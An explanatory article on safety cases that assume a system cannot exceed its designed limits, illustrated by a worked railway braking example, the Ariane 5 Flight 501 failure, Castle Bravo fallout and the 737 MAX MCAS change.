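# Safety cases that assume a system cannot exceed its designed operating envelope

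## What does a safety case assume about what a system can do?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear power stations, oil platforms and military aircraft write them, usually for a regulator that can stop the activity if the argument is unconvincing. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one around an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question.

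Many safety cases depend on the system staying within a limit, such as a maximum power for a reactor, a maximum speed for an aircraft, or a maximum task difficulty for an AI model. Analysts work out what could go wrong within that limit and show that the system can handle it. If the system is faster, stronger or more capable than they assumed, their conclusion may no longer follow, even if every part is working correctly.

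### Where the practice comes from

Most of the history of safety cases is British, and much of it follows accidents. In 1957 a plutonium production pile at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and burned for several hours. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that fire. *Safety Cases*, by the offshore safety official Wilkinson (2002), recounts that every nuclear plant needs a licence under the 1965 Act, and that a standard condition of the licence requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

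Other industries still worked to prescriptive rules. Wilkinson cites a 1965 rule that barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device. Rules like this are much less useful for new machines than for ones the rule-writers already know. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that whoever creates a risk should control it, with regulators setting goals and operators choosing how to meet them. Two chemical disasters strengthened the case for this approach. At Flixborough in 1974, several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped after a badly executed modification to the plant, and the explosion killed 28 people. Two years later, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. A European directive then required manufacturers to write safety reports on hazardous sites.

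The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and regulations requiring them offshore followed in 1992. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, notes that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. This doesn't show how much of the drop was due to safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the method, even if most practitioners think it works.

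Rail adopted safety cases when Britain restructured its railways after privatisation. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, in force from that February, required companies running trains or infrastructure to set out their safety policy, risk assessment, management systems and control measures. The government replaced this regime with a requirement for safety management systems in 2006. In defence, the turning point was the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan that same year. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found safety cases that had become "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper". The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, now publishes the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance meant to prevent a repeat.

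A safety case can acquire legal force once a regulator accepts it. Wilkinson describes regimes in which it is an offence to run an installation in any way other than the accepted case describes. A limit written into such a case legally binds the operator, but whether the machine can exceed that limit must be established with separate evidence.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's civil nuclear regulator, defines the three ingredients for its inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). A claim is a statement that the writer can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence, for example, that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, both in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is the set of supporting facts: calculations, test results and operating experience.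 The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim.

People who write safety cases tend to put their effort into evidence and neglect the argument, which should explain how the evidence connects to the safety requirements. The Military Aviation Authority takes this point from the safety engineer Tim Kelly.

In a safety case of any size, the top claim divides into smaller and smaller claims until each rests directly on evidence. Rushby uses an aircraft to show how this process can introduce an unstated assumption. Suppose an analyst shows that a component is safe on the ground, in the air, and in the transition between the two. The component is then safe at all times, provided that the aircraft has no fourth mode. The conclusion depends on that condition, though nobody may have written it down. A limit on capability often enters a safety case in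 the same way. Proof that the brakes can stop a train from any speed up to 100 km/h does little to show that the train is safe without a further claim that it never goes faster.

A defeater is a specific doubt or fact that, if true, would make a step of the argument fail. Rushby borrows the term from work on defeasible reasoning and describes defeaters as "rather like hazards to a system". He suggests that reviewers propose plausible defeaters for every step and check that the argument still holds, partly as a remedy for confirmation bias, since the people who write a safety case generally want it to succeed. For any step that depends on a limit, one possible defeater is that the system can exceed that limit.

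Kelly held that nobody can argue that a system is safe without considering the context of its use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to identify every limit and condition necessary for safety and to state the period for which the case is valid. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that a safety case should run from the start of development through to decommissioning, and they criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. On their view, the case should also cover a change of equipment ten years into a system's life.

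### Envelope, margin and exceedance

A system's operating envelope is the range of speeds, loads, durations, conditions or abilities for which engineers designed it and showed it to be safe. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, defines a power plant's safe operating envelope as the limits and conditions that keep the plant consistent with its safety analysis. It also requires that the operator be able to monitor and control those limits and conditions.

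"Safety margin" is harder to define, and the OECD has called it "a fuzzy term". Everyone agrees that it is a distance between two values, but not on which two. Nuclear analysts often measure from the regulator's acceptance limit to the point where a barrier loses its function. For a limit on what a system can do, the useful distance is from the highest value anyone expects or has measured to the value at which harm becomes possible. Engineers leave this margin because they are unsure of both values.

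An exceedance is an event in which a system or a hazard goes beyond a limit that the safety argument relied on. Airlines search recorded flight data for deviations from flight manual limits and standard procedures, such as flying above the maximum operating speed. The CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* calls this technique exceedance detection. An exceedance may hurt nobody because the margin absorbs it, and it then serves as a warning that the limit was weaker than the analysts thought.

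Safety analysis has traditionally focused on systems that do less than they should. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component could fail and how that would affect the system. The Indian standard *IS 15550* (2005) defines a failure mode as a way in which a product or process "could fail to perform" its function, with examples such as fatigue, erosion and wear. The categories in the car industry's handbook, as Quality Digest summarises it, include loss of function, degraded function, intermittent function and partial function. Some methods also cover excess. In a hazard and operability study, common in chemical plants, the team applies the word "more" to every flow, pressure and temperature. But the excess is usually traced to a fault, such as a valve that has stuck open, and analysts have no fault to start from when a component works perfectly and outperforms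 its specification.

### A faster train on an unchanged line

On a railway line with signals 650 m apart, a driver who passes a caution signal has to be able to stop before the next one, so the safety case depends on the claim that every train can stop within 650 m. A train braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and a braking rate of 0.7 m/s², this distance is about 551 m. That leaves 99 m to spare, or 18% of the stopping distance.

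The operator now buys a better locomotive, which runs at 120 km/h. The brakes still deliver 0.7 m/s², the signals work, and the driver applies full braking at the caution signal. The train needs about 794 m to stop, so it passes the stop signal at roughly 51 km/h and comes to rest 144 m beyond it, where another train may be standing. A search for faults would have missed this hazard because nothing has broken.

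The 18% margin in distance also left little room for extra speed. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a train would use up the spare 99 m at about 109 km/h, only 9% above the speed in the analysis. (For small margins, the percentage margin in speed is about half the percentage margin in distance.) The case was fairly robust to weak brakes, since braking could fall by 15%, from 0.7 to 0.59 m/s², before a train at 100 km/h overran. A margin is most informative when it is expressed in units of the quantity that might grow, which here was speed.

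The argument rests on four claims: signals stand at least 650 m apart, brakes deliver at least 0.7 m/s², drivers brake at once, and no train exceeds 100 km/h. The conclusion follows from them by arithmetic. Rushby would like all safety cases to have this form, with strictly deductive reasoning, so that any doubt is confined to the evidence. A surveyor can check the signals and a test crew can check the brakes. The claim about speed is harder to judge, because "no train on this line exceeds 100 km/h" can mean three different things.

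### Enforced, derived and observed limits

A mechanism may enforce the limit by stopping the system from passing it. The safety case would then state that a governor on every locomotive cuts power and applies the brakes at 100 km/h. The nuclear counterpart is what the CNSC calls a safety system setting, the value at which a safety system acts automatically to keep the plant from passing a safety limit. The evidence has to concern the mechanism, including whether it can limit the strongest engine that might come onto the line, how often it fails, who checks its calibration, whether a crew can switch it off, and whether every locomotive has one.

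Enforced limits fail when the mechanism breaks, drifts, reacts too late or controls the wrong thing. For example, a governor that only cuts power will not stop a heavy train from speeding up downhill. Small errors are tolerable, since a train that the governor lets reach 103 km/h still stops in about 585 m. An enforced limit is attractive because the safety argument hardly depends on what the locomotive could do without it. However powerful the new engine is, the argument holds as long as the governor can still override it. A lineside sign reading "100" is much weaker because it works only if drivers obey it, so the safety case would need evidence about drivers.

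A derived limit is one calculated from theory or design data. The safety case would read: "At full power, on level track with a standard load, the locomotive's pull balances the train's resistance at 100 km/h." This claim needs a model that engineers have checked against measurements, correct inputs, and a clear statement of the conditions. The calculation goes wrong if the model leaves something out (a gradient, a tail wind, a train with half the usual carriages) or if an input changes afterward. How much extra power would use up the margin depends on how resistance changes with speed. If resistance grows with the square of speed, as air drag does, the power needed grows with the cube, and reaching 109 km/h takes about 30% more. If resistance barely changes with speed, about 9% is enough, and a real train falls somewhere between.

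As with the better locomotive, operators of existing nuclear plants raise the power output, extend the plant's life or burn the fuel for longer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) warned that such changes could push a plant to the edge of its original design envelope, or possibly beyond it, while the plant still met every regulatory requirement. The agency was particularly worried about combinations of changes, which can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

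In the railway example, suppose a new cab layout delays the driver's braking by two seconds. At 100 km/h the train now stops in 607 m. With the old cab and a new timetable that allows 105 km/h, it stops in 608 m. Either distance is acceptable, but with both changes the train needs 666 m and overruns the signal. Together the changes add 115 m, slightly more than the 112 m total of their separate effects. Two teams could each correctly approve their own change and still leave the line unsafe. Nuclear and aviation engineers have developed ways to plan for conditions beyond the design limits, but somebody first has to notice that the plant or aircraft has moved towards those conditions.

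An observed limit is inferred from never having seen the system exceed it. The safety case would read: "In 10,000 recorded runs, no train has exceeded 100 km/h." The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts operating experience as one kind of evidence, but adds that key safety claims usually need several kinds. The claims the record can support depend on its length, the accuracy of the speed measurements and how closely future runs resemble past ones.

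Even if the runs are independent and alike, a speed log of 10,000 runs without an exceedance shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. On a line with 50 trains a day, that could still mean an overspeeding train every nine or ten weeks. The assumptions are also the weak part of this argument. The old locomotives may have been incapable of more than 100 km/h, or they may have been capable of 130 but kept to a slow timetable by their drivers. The speed log would look the same in both cases, so it can't show what the trains are capable of, which is what the safety case has to establish.

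The new locomotive makes the log nearly worthless as evidence, since none of the 10,000 runs used one. To learn the locomotive's top speed, the operator would have to test it at full power with a light train on a closed stretch of line, preferably downhill.

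## Why did equipment proven on Ariane 4 destroy the faster Ariane 5?

On 4 June 1996 the European Space Agency (ESA) launched its Ariane 5 rocket for the first time, from Kourou in French Guiana. The rocket's navigation units were practically the same as those on the older, slower Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off both units shut down, because Ariane 5 was gaining horizontal speed faster than their software could handle. The rocket broke up within seconds, with four scientific satellites on board.

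ESA and the French space agency, CNES, appointed a board of inquiry under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) appeared within seven weeks and draws on unusually good evidence. Searchers found both navigation units in the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators recovered details of the failure from the units' memories. A simulation using the rocket's actual trajectory reproduced the chain of events.

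### From alignment to break-up

The navigation unit, or inertial reference system, calculates the rocket's orientation and velocity using gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. Ariane 5 carried two, one active and one running as a back-up. They sent their results to the main on-board computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling its nozzles.

Before launch, each unit works out which way is down and which way is north by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation while the rocket stands still on the pad. This alignment takes 45 minutes or more. On earlier Ariane models, a hold in the last seconds of the countdown could have forced the crew to repeat it and miss a short launch window. Engineers therefore let the alignment software run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. This feature was useful once, in 1989.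 Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

On Ariane 5, flight mode began about ten seconds before lift-off, so the alignment software was still running for the first 40 seconds of flight, when its results were meaningless. One of those results was the "horizontal bias", an indicator of alignment precision that depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

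Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, the horizontal bias had grown too large to convert, and the back-up unit's processor stopped. The active unit stopped for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The alignment software was due to stop running ten seconds after the shutdown. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data, and the computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. At 39 seconds after the ignition command, about 32 seconds after lift-off, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

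Flight 501 was, if anything, slow for an Ariane 5. *Ariane-5* (de Dalmau and Gigou, 1997), an article in ESA's bulletin, reports that the rocket left the pad with about 17% less acceleration than predicted. After 30 seconds it was 100 m too low and travelling at Mach 0.53 instead of 0.56. These figures were within specification. Anyone watching the launch for excessive speed would have seen nothing wrong, because the limit the rocket exceeded was Ariane 4's.

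### The case for leaving three variables unprotected

The engineers who designed the software knew that a conversion could overflow, but protecting every conversion would have taken processing time, and they aimed to use no more than 80% of the processor's capacity. They examined each operation that could cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they judged that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

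Protecting only four of the seven variables amounts to arguing that no conversion error will stop the processor, because the code handles the error for those four and the others never get large enough to cause one. For the other three, the argument relied only on a limit derived for Ariane 4.

The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take when the alignment software ran in flight. The source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision. The volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers, though the Board did not think anyone had meant to hide it.

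Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, are more generous. They hold that the analysis was right for the Ariane 4 trajectory and stopped being right for Ariane 5. The Board confirms that on Ariane 4 the variable could not reach the limit and had an adequate margin, but its findings suggest that the engineers reached this conclusion without establishing it. This matters for reuse because an Ariane 5 engineer could have repeated a worked calculation with the new trajectory, but could not do the same with a judgement that the margin was "large".

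It may well have been large. Suppose the horizontal bias peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4. It could then have tripled without harm, which most engineers would consider ample. If it grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, though, the fivefold increase on Ariane 5 would have taken it to 50,000. Only a peak below about 6,550 would have been safe on the new rocket. (The 10,000 is invented, and the true relation to velocity may be less simple. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, points out that the program may also have scaled the value before storing it, in which case 32,767 would stand for some other quantity.)

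The partners then agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the navigation unit's requirements and specification. The supplier could therefore meet the specification in full with a unit that would fail on every Ariane 5 flight. As *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) observes, software verification could have found the problem only if the specification had included the new range of values.

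### What the Ariane 4 flights could show

The unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, according to Furniss, who covered the inquiry for *Flight International*. The Board presumed that the project kept the alignment feature because of this record, on the view that it was unwise to change software that worked well. Schäbe and Braband (2015) say in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that the project also cut back testing and validation because of the record.

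Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, use a model to explain why such a record can mislead. They treat a program as a fixed rule that turns its whole input history into an output. Some histories lead to correct outputs and others to incorrect ones, and only a change to the program can alter which do. An unchanged program therefore fails only as often as its environment supplies one of the bad histories. A service record estimates that frequency for the environment it comes from. Ariane 4 trajectories never supplied a history that overflowed the horizontal bias, but the planned Ariane 5 trajectory would have supplied one every time. With the same code, the probability of failure went from practically zero to practically one.

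Schäbe and Braband conclude that a proven-in-use argument needs similar components, similar environments that are typical of the intended use, and complete records of failures and operating time. Even if the two rockets had flown alike, the Ariane 4 record would have provided little evidence. Schäbe and Braband generously count 116 missions up to 2003 at one hour each, which gives 116 hours. The lowest safety grade in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. By the same statistical rule used for the railway's speed log, 57 flights without a failure show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one flight in 20 would fail.

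Even a thousand successful Ariane 4 launches would not have shown how the unit behaved at Ariane 5's horizontal velocities. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) traces the failure to an assumption about the physical environment that was built into the software when Ariane 4 was designed. That assumption held on every successful flight, so the flights made the unit look more dependable without testing the assumption.

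### Two identical units

A back-up is a good defence against random faults. If each navigation unit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns were independent, both would break down on one flight in a million. But a back-up with the same design has the same design faults. The two units on Ariane 5 had the same hardware and software and sensed the same motion, so an input that stopped one was bound to stop the other, and the back-up stopped first.

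In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996), a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, argues that, as a general rule, designers may rely on identical back-ups only if they have proved that the design contains no faults. Without that proof, they need back-ups of different designs. Adding more identical units would not have saved Flight 501.

The unit's response to errors came from the same way of thinking about failure. The specification required that, on any software exception, the unit should report a failure, store the details in memory and stop its processor. This is reasonable if the most likely cause is a broken component, because a healthy unit can then take over. The shutdown is also irreversible, since a unit restarted in flight cannot easily recover the rocket's orientation. The Board attributed the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing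 only random hardware failures. On Flight 501, two units shut down under this rule although neither had a hardware fault.

The failed calculation was useless by then, so the software could have abandoned the alignment and continued measuring without losing anything the rocket needed. The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

Le Lann found another weakness in the link to the main computer. The computer had no separate way to handle an error message, so it steered by the message as if it were flight data. He conceded that separating error messages from flight data would not have saved this flight, because both sources of guidance had already failed, but he thought the weakness could cause another failure later.

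### The test that nobody ran

The unit passed demanding environmental tests, some harsher than anything expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it on Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. A test bench cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but engineers could have fed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotated it. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault, whether the supplier ran it or the customer ran it before accepting the unit.

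Simulations of the whole rocket were a second chance to catch the fault. Engineers ran many complete simulated flights at a special facility, with much of the real equipment connected, and tried the planned trajectory, degraded trajectories and equipment failures. The original plan was to include the real navigation units and feed them artificial sensor signals, but in 1992 the project decided to use software that imitated the units' output instead. That software didn't contain the faulty conversion, so no simulated trajectory could trigger the overflow.

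The project had four reasons for leaving the real units out of the system test. Engineers considered the units fully qualified by their own tests. The electronics generating the test signals were too imprecise to check the accuracy of navigation. Some failures could be simulated only with a model. The units ran in cycles of 1 millisecond and the simulator in cycles of 6, which made them harder to connect. The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong. Analysis and computer simulation could have demonstrated the accuracy separately, and the system test was meant to show whether the real parts worked together on this rocket.

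The first reason is the weakest, because it relied on the equipment tests to show how the units would behave, and those tests followed a specification that omitted Ariane 5's trajectory.

### Was it just an overflow bug?

Flight 501 has become famous as a programming blunder. In *Sometimes a Bug Is More Than a Nuisance*, published in the *New York Times*, Gleick (1996) summed it up as "One bug, one crash" and counted the conversion among the "careless lines of code" in the history of computing. SIAM News also attributed the failure to a software error in its headline, *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*.

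The Board's report partly supports this account. The Board named the conversion error and the lack of protection as the primary technical causes, and its formal conclusion attributed the failure to "specification and design errors" in the unit's software. But it also wrote that the error "in itself did not cause the mission to fail", and it called the decision to stop the processor fatal. The flight would probably have survived if the alignment software had ended at lift-off, or if an error in that software had stopped only the alignment. It is also wrong to call this line of code "careless", because engineers had examined the conversion and deliberately left it unprotected, with the agreement of several organisations.

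Specialists have since argued about what kind of mistake it was. Jézéquel and Meyer call it a "reuse specification error". They think that writing the condition into the code, as a formal precondition that anyone reusing the routine must satisfy, would probably have prevented the crash. Garlington doubts this, because a team that thought an overflow practically impossible might never have written the condition, and a reviewer at the supplier would have had no Ariane 5 trajectory to check it against. Jézéquel and Meyer's sample precondition also sets no lower limit, and it applies to an integer, although the overflow happened while the software was producing that integer. Garlington puts more trust in an integrated test, which would have caught the error without any change to the code.

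Peter Ladkin, in a note for the University of Bielefeld (1998), classes the failure as a requirements error because the Ariane 5 requirements omitted the Ariane 4 range. He also partly blames the programming language, which he thinks should have forced programmers to mark every place where they chose not to handle an error, so that the people examining the safety case would see each one. He adds that examiners might skim over such a marker.

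Le Lann rejects the software explanation, arguing that if the designers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16 bits of storage, the rocket would have crashed in the same way and the Board would have reported a hardware error. On this view, the rocket failed because nobody responsible for the whole system worked out how large the value could get on Ariane 5. Le Lann makes the same point in the title of a later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*.

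The thought experiment is convincing about the cause. Le Lann's complaint that the Board's recommendations deal almost exclusively with software is less convincing, since they also call for trajectory data in specifications, complete system tests with real equipment and clearer authority among the partners. An overflow did trigger the loss of the rocket, but someone who took that as the explanation would add a range check on one variable, leaving two others unprotected and the shutdown rule in place.

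### Declared limitations and software presumed faulty

The Board made 14 recommendations, but its most important remedy for safety cases, a mandatory "declaration of limitation" for every mission-critical device, appears in its discussion of testing. The declaration would state the operating restrictions that result from the device's design choices. For the navigation unit, it might have given a maximum horizontal velocity for the first 40 seconds of flight, which anyone with the Ariane 5 trajectory could have checked in minutes. But a statement that the horizontal bias must fit into 16 bits would have meant little to a trajectory specialist.

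A device's makers can declare only the limits they know about. In this case they did know, because they had listed the seven variables at risk. To catch limits that nobody has noticed, the Board recommended reviewing all flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies, and to verify the range of every internal variable. It also wanted outside reviewers to judge the substance of the arguments, not just check that someone had done the verification, and it asked for the documents that justify the code to get as much attention as the code.

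The Board also favoured assuming that software is faulty until the best accepted methods demonstrate that it is correct, whereas the Ariane programme had assumed that software was correct until it was shown to be at fault. Under the Board's rule, a clean flight record is not enough to approve software for a new rocket, and back-ups must be planned for software failures as well as hardware failures.

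Jézéquel and Meyer thought some of the recommendations might be overkill and others would be very expensive. They also argued that engineers who have proved a condition cannot occur may skip the check for it, because a program that checked for everything would never do any useful work. This is a fair point about proofs, but the Ariane engineers had only a judgement about a different rocket. The Board's rule calls for a demonstration but does not specify whether it should come from proof, analysis or testing.

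ESA and CNES accepted every recommendation and turned them into more than 40 actions. According to De Dalmau and Gigou, the navigation unit was changed so that alignment ended at lift-off and an error no longer shut down the processor. If the processor stopped anyway, the unit would hold its last valid values. Engineers connected a real unit's processor to the simulation facility, and the programme began to register the flight limits of all its on-board software. The company that integrated the rocket also became its "software architect", responsible for checking the software inside other firms' equipment. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) put the financial impact of the failure at 288 million ECU, the euro's predecessor.

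ESA (1998) reported that the next Ariane 5 performed well overall, although it rolled more than expected for unrelated reasons. After a later enquiry into Ariane 5, SpaceWar's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* reported plans to better check a few parameters that the simulator tests before each launch inherently could not verify.

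## In what other ways have machines gone beyond the limits in their safety analysis?

Ariane 5 left its predecessor's envelope by flying faster, but machines can pass the limits in their safety analyses in other ways. The limit may come from a mistaken theory, as it did at Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test. Designers may make a system more powerful after assessing its hazards, as Boeing did on the 737 MAX. Operators may also use a machine in ways its designers didn't expect. Soldiers ran a Patriot air defence battery for days, though its designers had expected it to run for hours, and NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity performed so well that its operators flew it over ground its navigation could not handle.

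### Castle Bravo and the missing debris

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded an experimental hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons (million tons of TNT), but it yielded 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the designers underestimated how much the bomb's lithium fuel would contribute because they treated one form of it, lithium-7, as inert. Within hours, radioactive fallout was falling on inhabited atolls more than 100 miles to the east.

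The bomb's yield was two and a half times the predicted figure, but Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, reject this as the explanation. Eleven days before the test, the designers had sent an upper limit for the yield to Joint Task Force Seven, the military and scientific organisation running the tests. They did not expect the bomb to reach that limit but thought safety planning should allow for it, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within the range they considered possible. The task force's policy was to protect people against the maximum possible yield, and equipment only against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher figure of his own to set safe distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives.

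Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Ristvet at a defence agency, so both had some reason to defend the planners. But they document their case closely and criticise the task force on other points.

On their account, the limit that failed was a derived one about fallout. To predict where debris would land, the planners assumed that it came from a column 15 miles wide, reaching the base of the stratosphere. They expected anything carried higher to come down so slowly that it would be thinly spread and much less radioactive when it landed. Their main evidence was Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which survey teams could account for only about 5% of the debris. The rest could have stayed in the stratosphere or fallen into the ocean, where nobody was yet sampling for it. Oceanographers first surveyed the sea for fallout two months after Bravo, following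 another test in the same series.

The planners did not fully trust the theory, so they added three margins. They allowed for 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included particles as small as 70 micrometres instead of 100, and widened each side of the danger zone by 15 degrees instead of 10. But all three margins applied to debris from the same 15-mile column. Ten minutes after the explosion, the top of Bravo's cloud was 75 miles across and still growing, and coarse fragments of coral were dropping out of it. Potentially lethal fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours.

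In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling of Mike's cloud, reported that some fallout might have come from the cloud's stratospheric top. This might have undermined the planners' safety argument, but they treated it as academic because particles falling at the usual rate would take more than 12 hours to reach the ground.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a bomb of the expected size would still have contaminated the atolls, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud depend only weakly on yield. They cite Union, a 7-megaton test a few weeks later, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, three times the width the planners had assumed for Bravo. However, Union's cloud covered only about 36% of the area of Bravo's at the same age, so a smaller Bravo might well have given the islanders a smaller dose. The extra yield probably worsened an accident that the fallout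 theory had already made likely.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed a shift in the wind. But the task force found that the important high-altitude winds had differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error.

### A danger area drawn for secrecy

The US Navy had closed a "Danger Area" of 57,000 square miles around the test site to stop foreign observers from learning how powerful the bombs were. Officials had set its eastern edge just short of Ailinginae Atoll so that the people of neighbouring Rongelap could keep fishing and gathering breadfruit there. For radiation, the task force used a separate wedge-shaped zone that followed the forecast winds and could not include inhabited islands. Anyone who mistook the Danger Area for a safety limit would have thought that a ship outside it was safe.

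The Japanese fishing boat *Fukuryu Maru* was outside the danger zone for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, by 14 miles according to the National Security Archive and by roughly 25 according to Kunkle and Ristvet. Radar searches before the test missed the boat, and fallout contaminated its 23 crew members. One of them died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have aggravated. After the boat returned to Japan, the US Pacific commander declared a danger zone ten times as large.

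### Two days on Rongelap

The first warning from an inhabited atoll came from an automatic radiation monitor on Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. The monitor's scale ended at 0.1 roentgens an hour (a roentgen is a unit of gamma-ray exposure). About seven hours after the explosion, the reading passed the top of the scale. The men, who had not been trained to interpret the readings, reported it as "over 100" thousandths of a roentgen an hour.

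The commanders had some reason to doubt the report. These monitors had often broken down, and a broken one could also read off the scale. A cloud-tracking aircraft they believed was near Rongerik had found no radioactivity in the air, though they learned days later that it had never gone there. They also treated the top of the scale, 0.1 roentgens an hour, as the actual reading, and calculated that this rate at that stage would add up to no more than 3.9 roentgens over a lifetime, the limit for their own staff. A later estimate put the servicemen's dose at 78 roentgens, 20 times the limit.

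At 19:45 a second aircraft reported contamination near Rongerik, and at about 21:00 the weather station reported that the pen had been off the chart since early afternoon. Kunkle and Ristvet judge that the commanders then knew enough to conclude that Rongerik and Rongelap needed evacuating. The commanders had instead asked for two survey flights, and both requests sat in the flagship's radio room for about 12 hours. The next morning Captain Louis Chrestensen, a trained radiation monitor, flew to Rongerik, measured dangerous levels and began evacuating the station on his own initiative. His readings did not reach the commanders until early afternoon.

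The people of Rongelap waited another day to be evacuated. A survey flight confirmed the danger there at 13:40 on 2 March, but the Pacific commander had declined before the tests to provide dedicated evacuation ships, and the task force's own patrol ships were several hours away. That evening monitors measured 1.4 roentgens an hour in the village, 14 times the highest reading the instrument on Rongerik could show, even though the radioactivity had been decaying for a day and a half.

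A seaplane and a destroyer escort took 64 people off Rongelap Island on the morning of 3 March, finishing almost 53 hours after the explosion. The ship then collected 18 more who were fishing at Ailinginae, and another ship evacuated 154 people from Utirik on 4 March. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout, but Jabwe, Rongelap's health practitioner, had closed the wells and cisterns.

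The people on Rongelap Island received about 130 roentgens, 33 times the task force's limit for its own staff. Many evacuees were nauseous, and over the following weeks some lost hair and developed skin burns. Kunkle and Ristvet consider it beyond doubt that the Rongelap evacuees, especially the children, suffered medically.

The task force decided not to evacuate the roughly 400 people of Ailuk because it expected their lifetime dose to stay below 20 roentgens. A later estimate was 13 roentgens, still more than three times the staff limit. Two ships were available, and an evacuation on 4 March would have cut the dose by about two-thirds. But the surf at Utirik had nearly overturned two rafts full of evacuees, and no standard existed for deciding when to move civilians.

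Joint Task Force Seven reviewed the Bravo test in April 1954 in *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE*. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the task force concluded planners must treat the source of the fallout as an area about 100 miles across. Doctors recommended that the exposed people of Rongelap receive no further radiation for at least 12 years, but the islanders returned after three, when gamma radiation on the island was still about eight times the normal background.

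### MCAS after the hazard assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. The size and position of its engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

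Boeing's early hazard assessment of the 737 MAX's MCAS software covered a version that was meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false activation could now move the stabiliser more than four times as far as in the early assessment.

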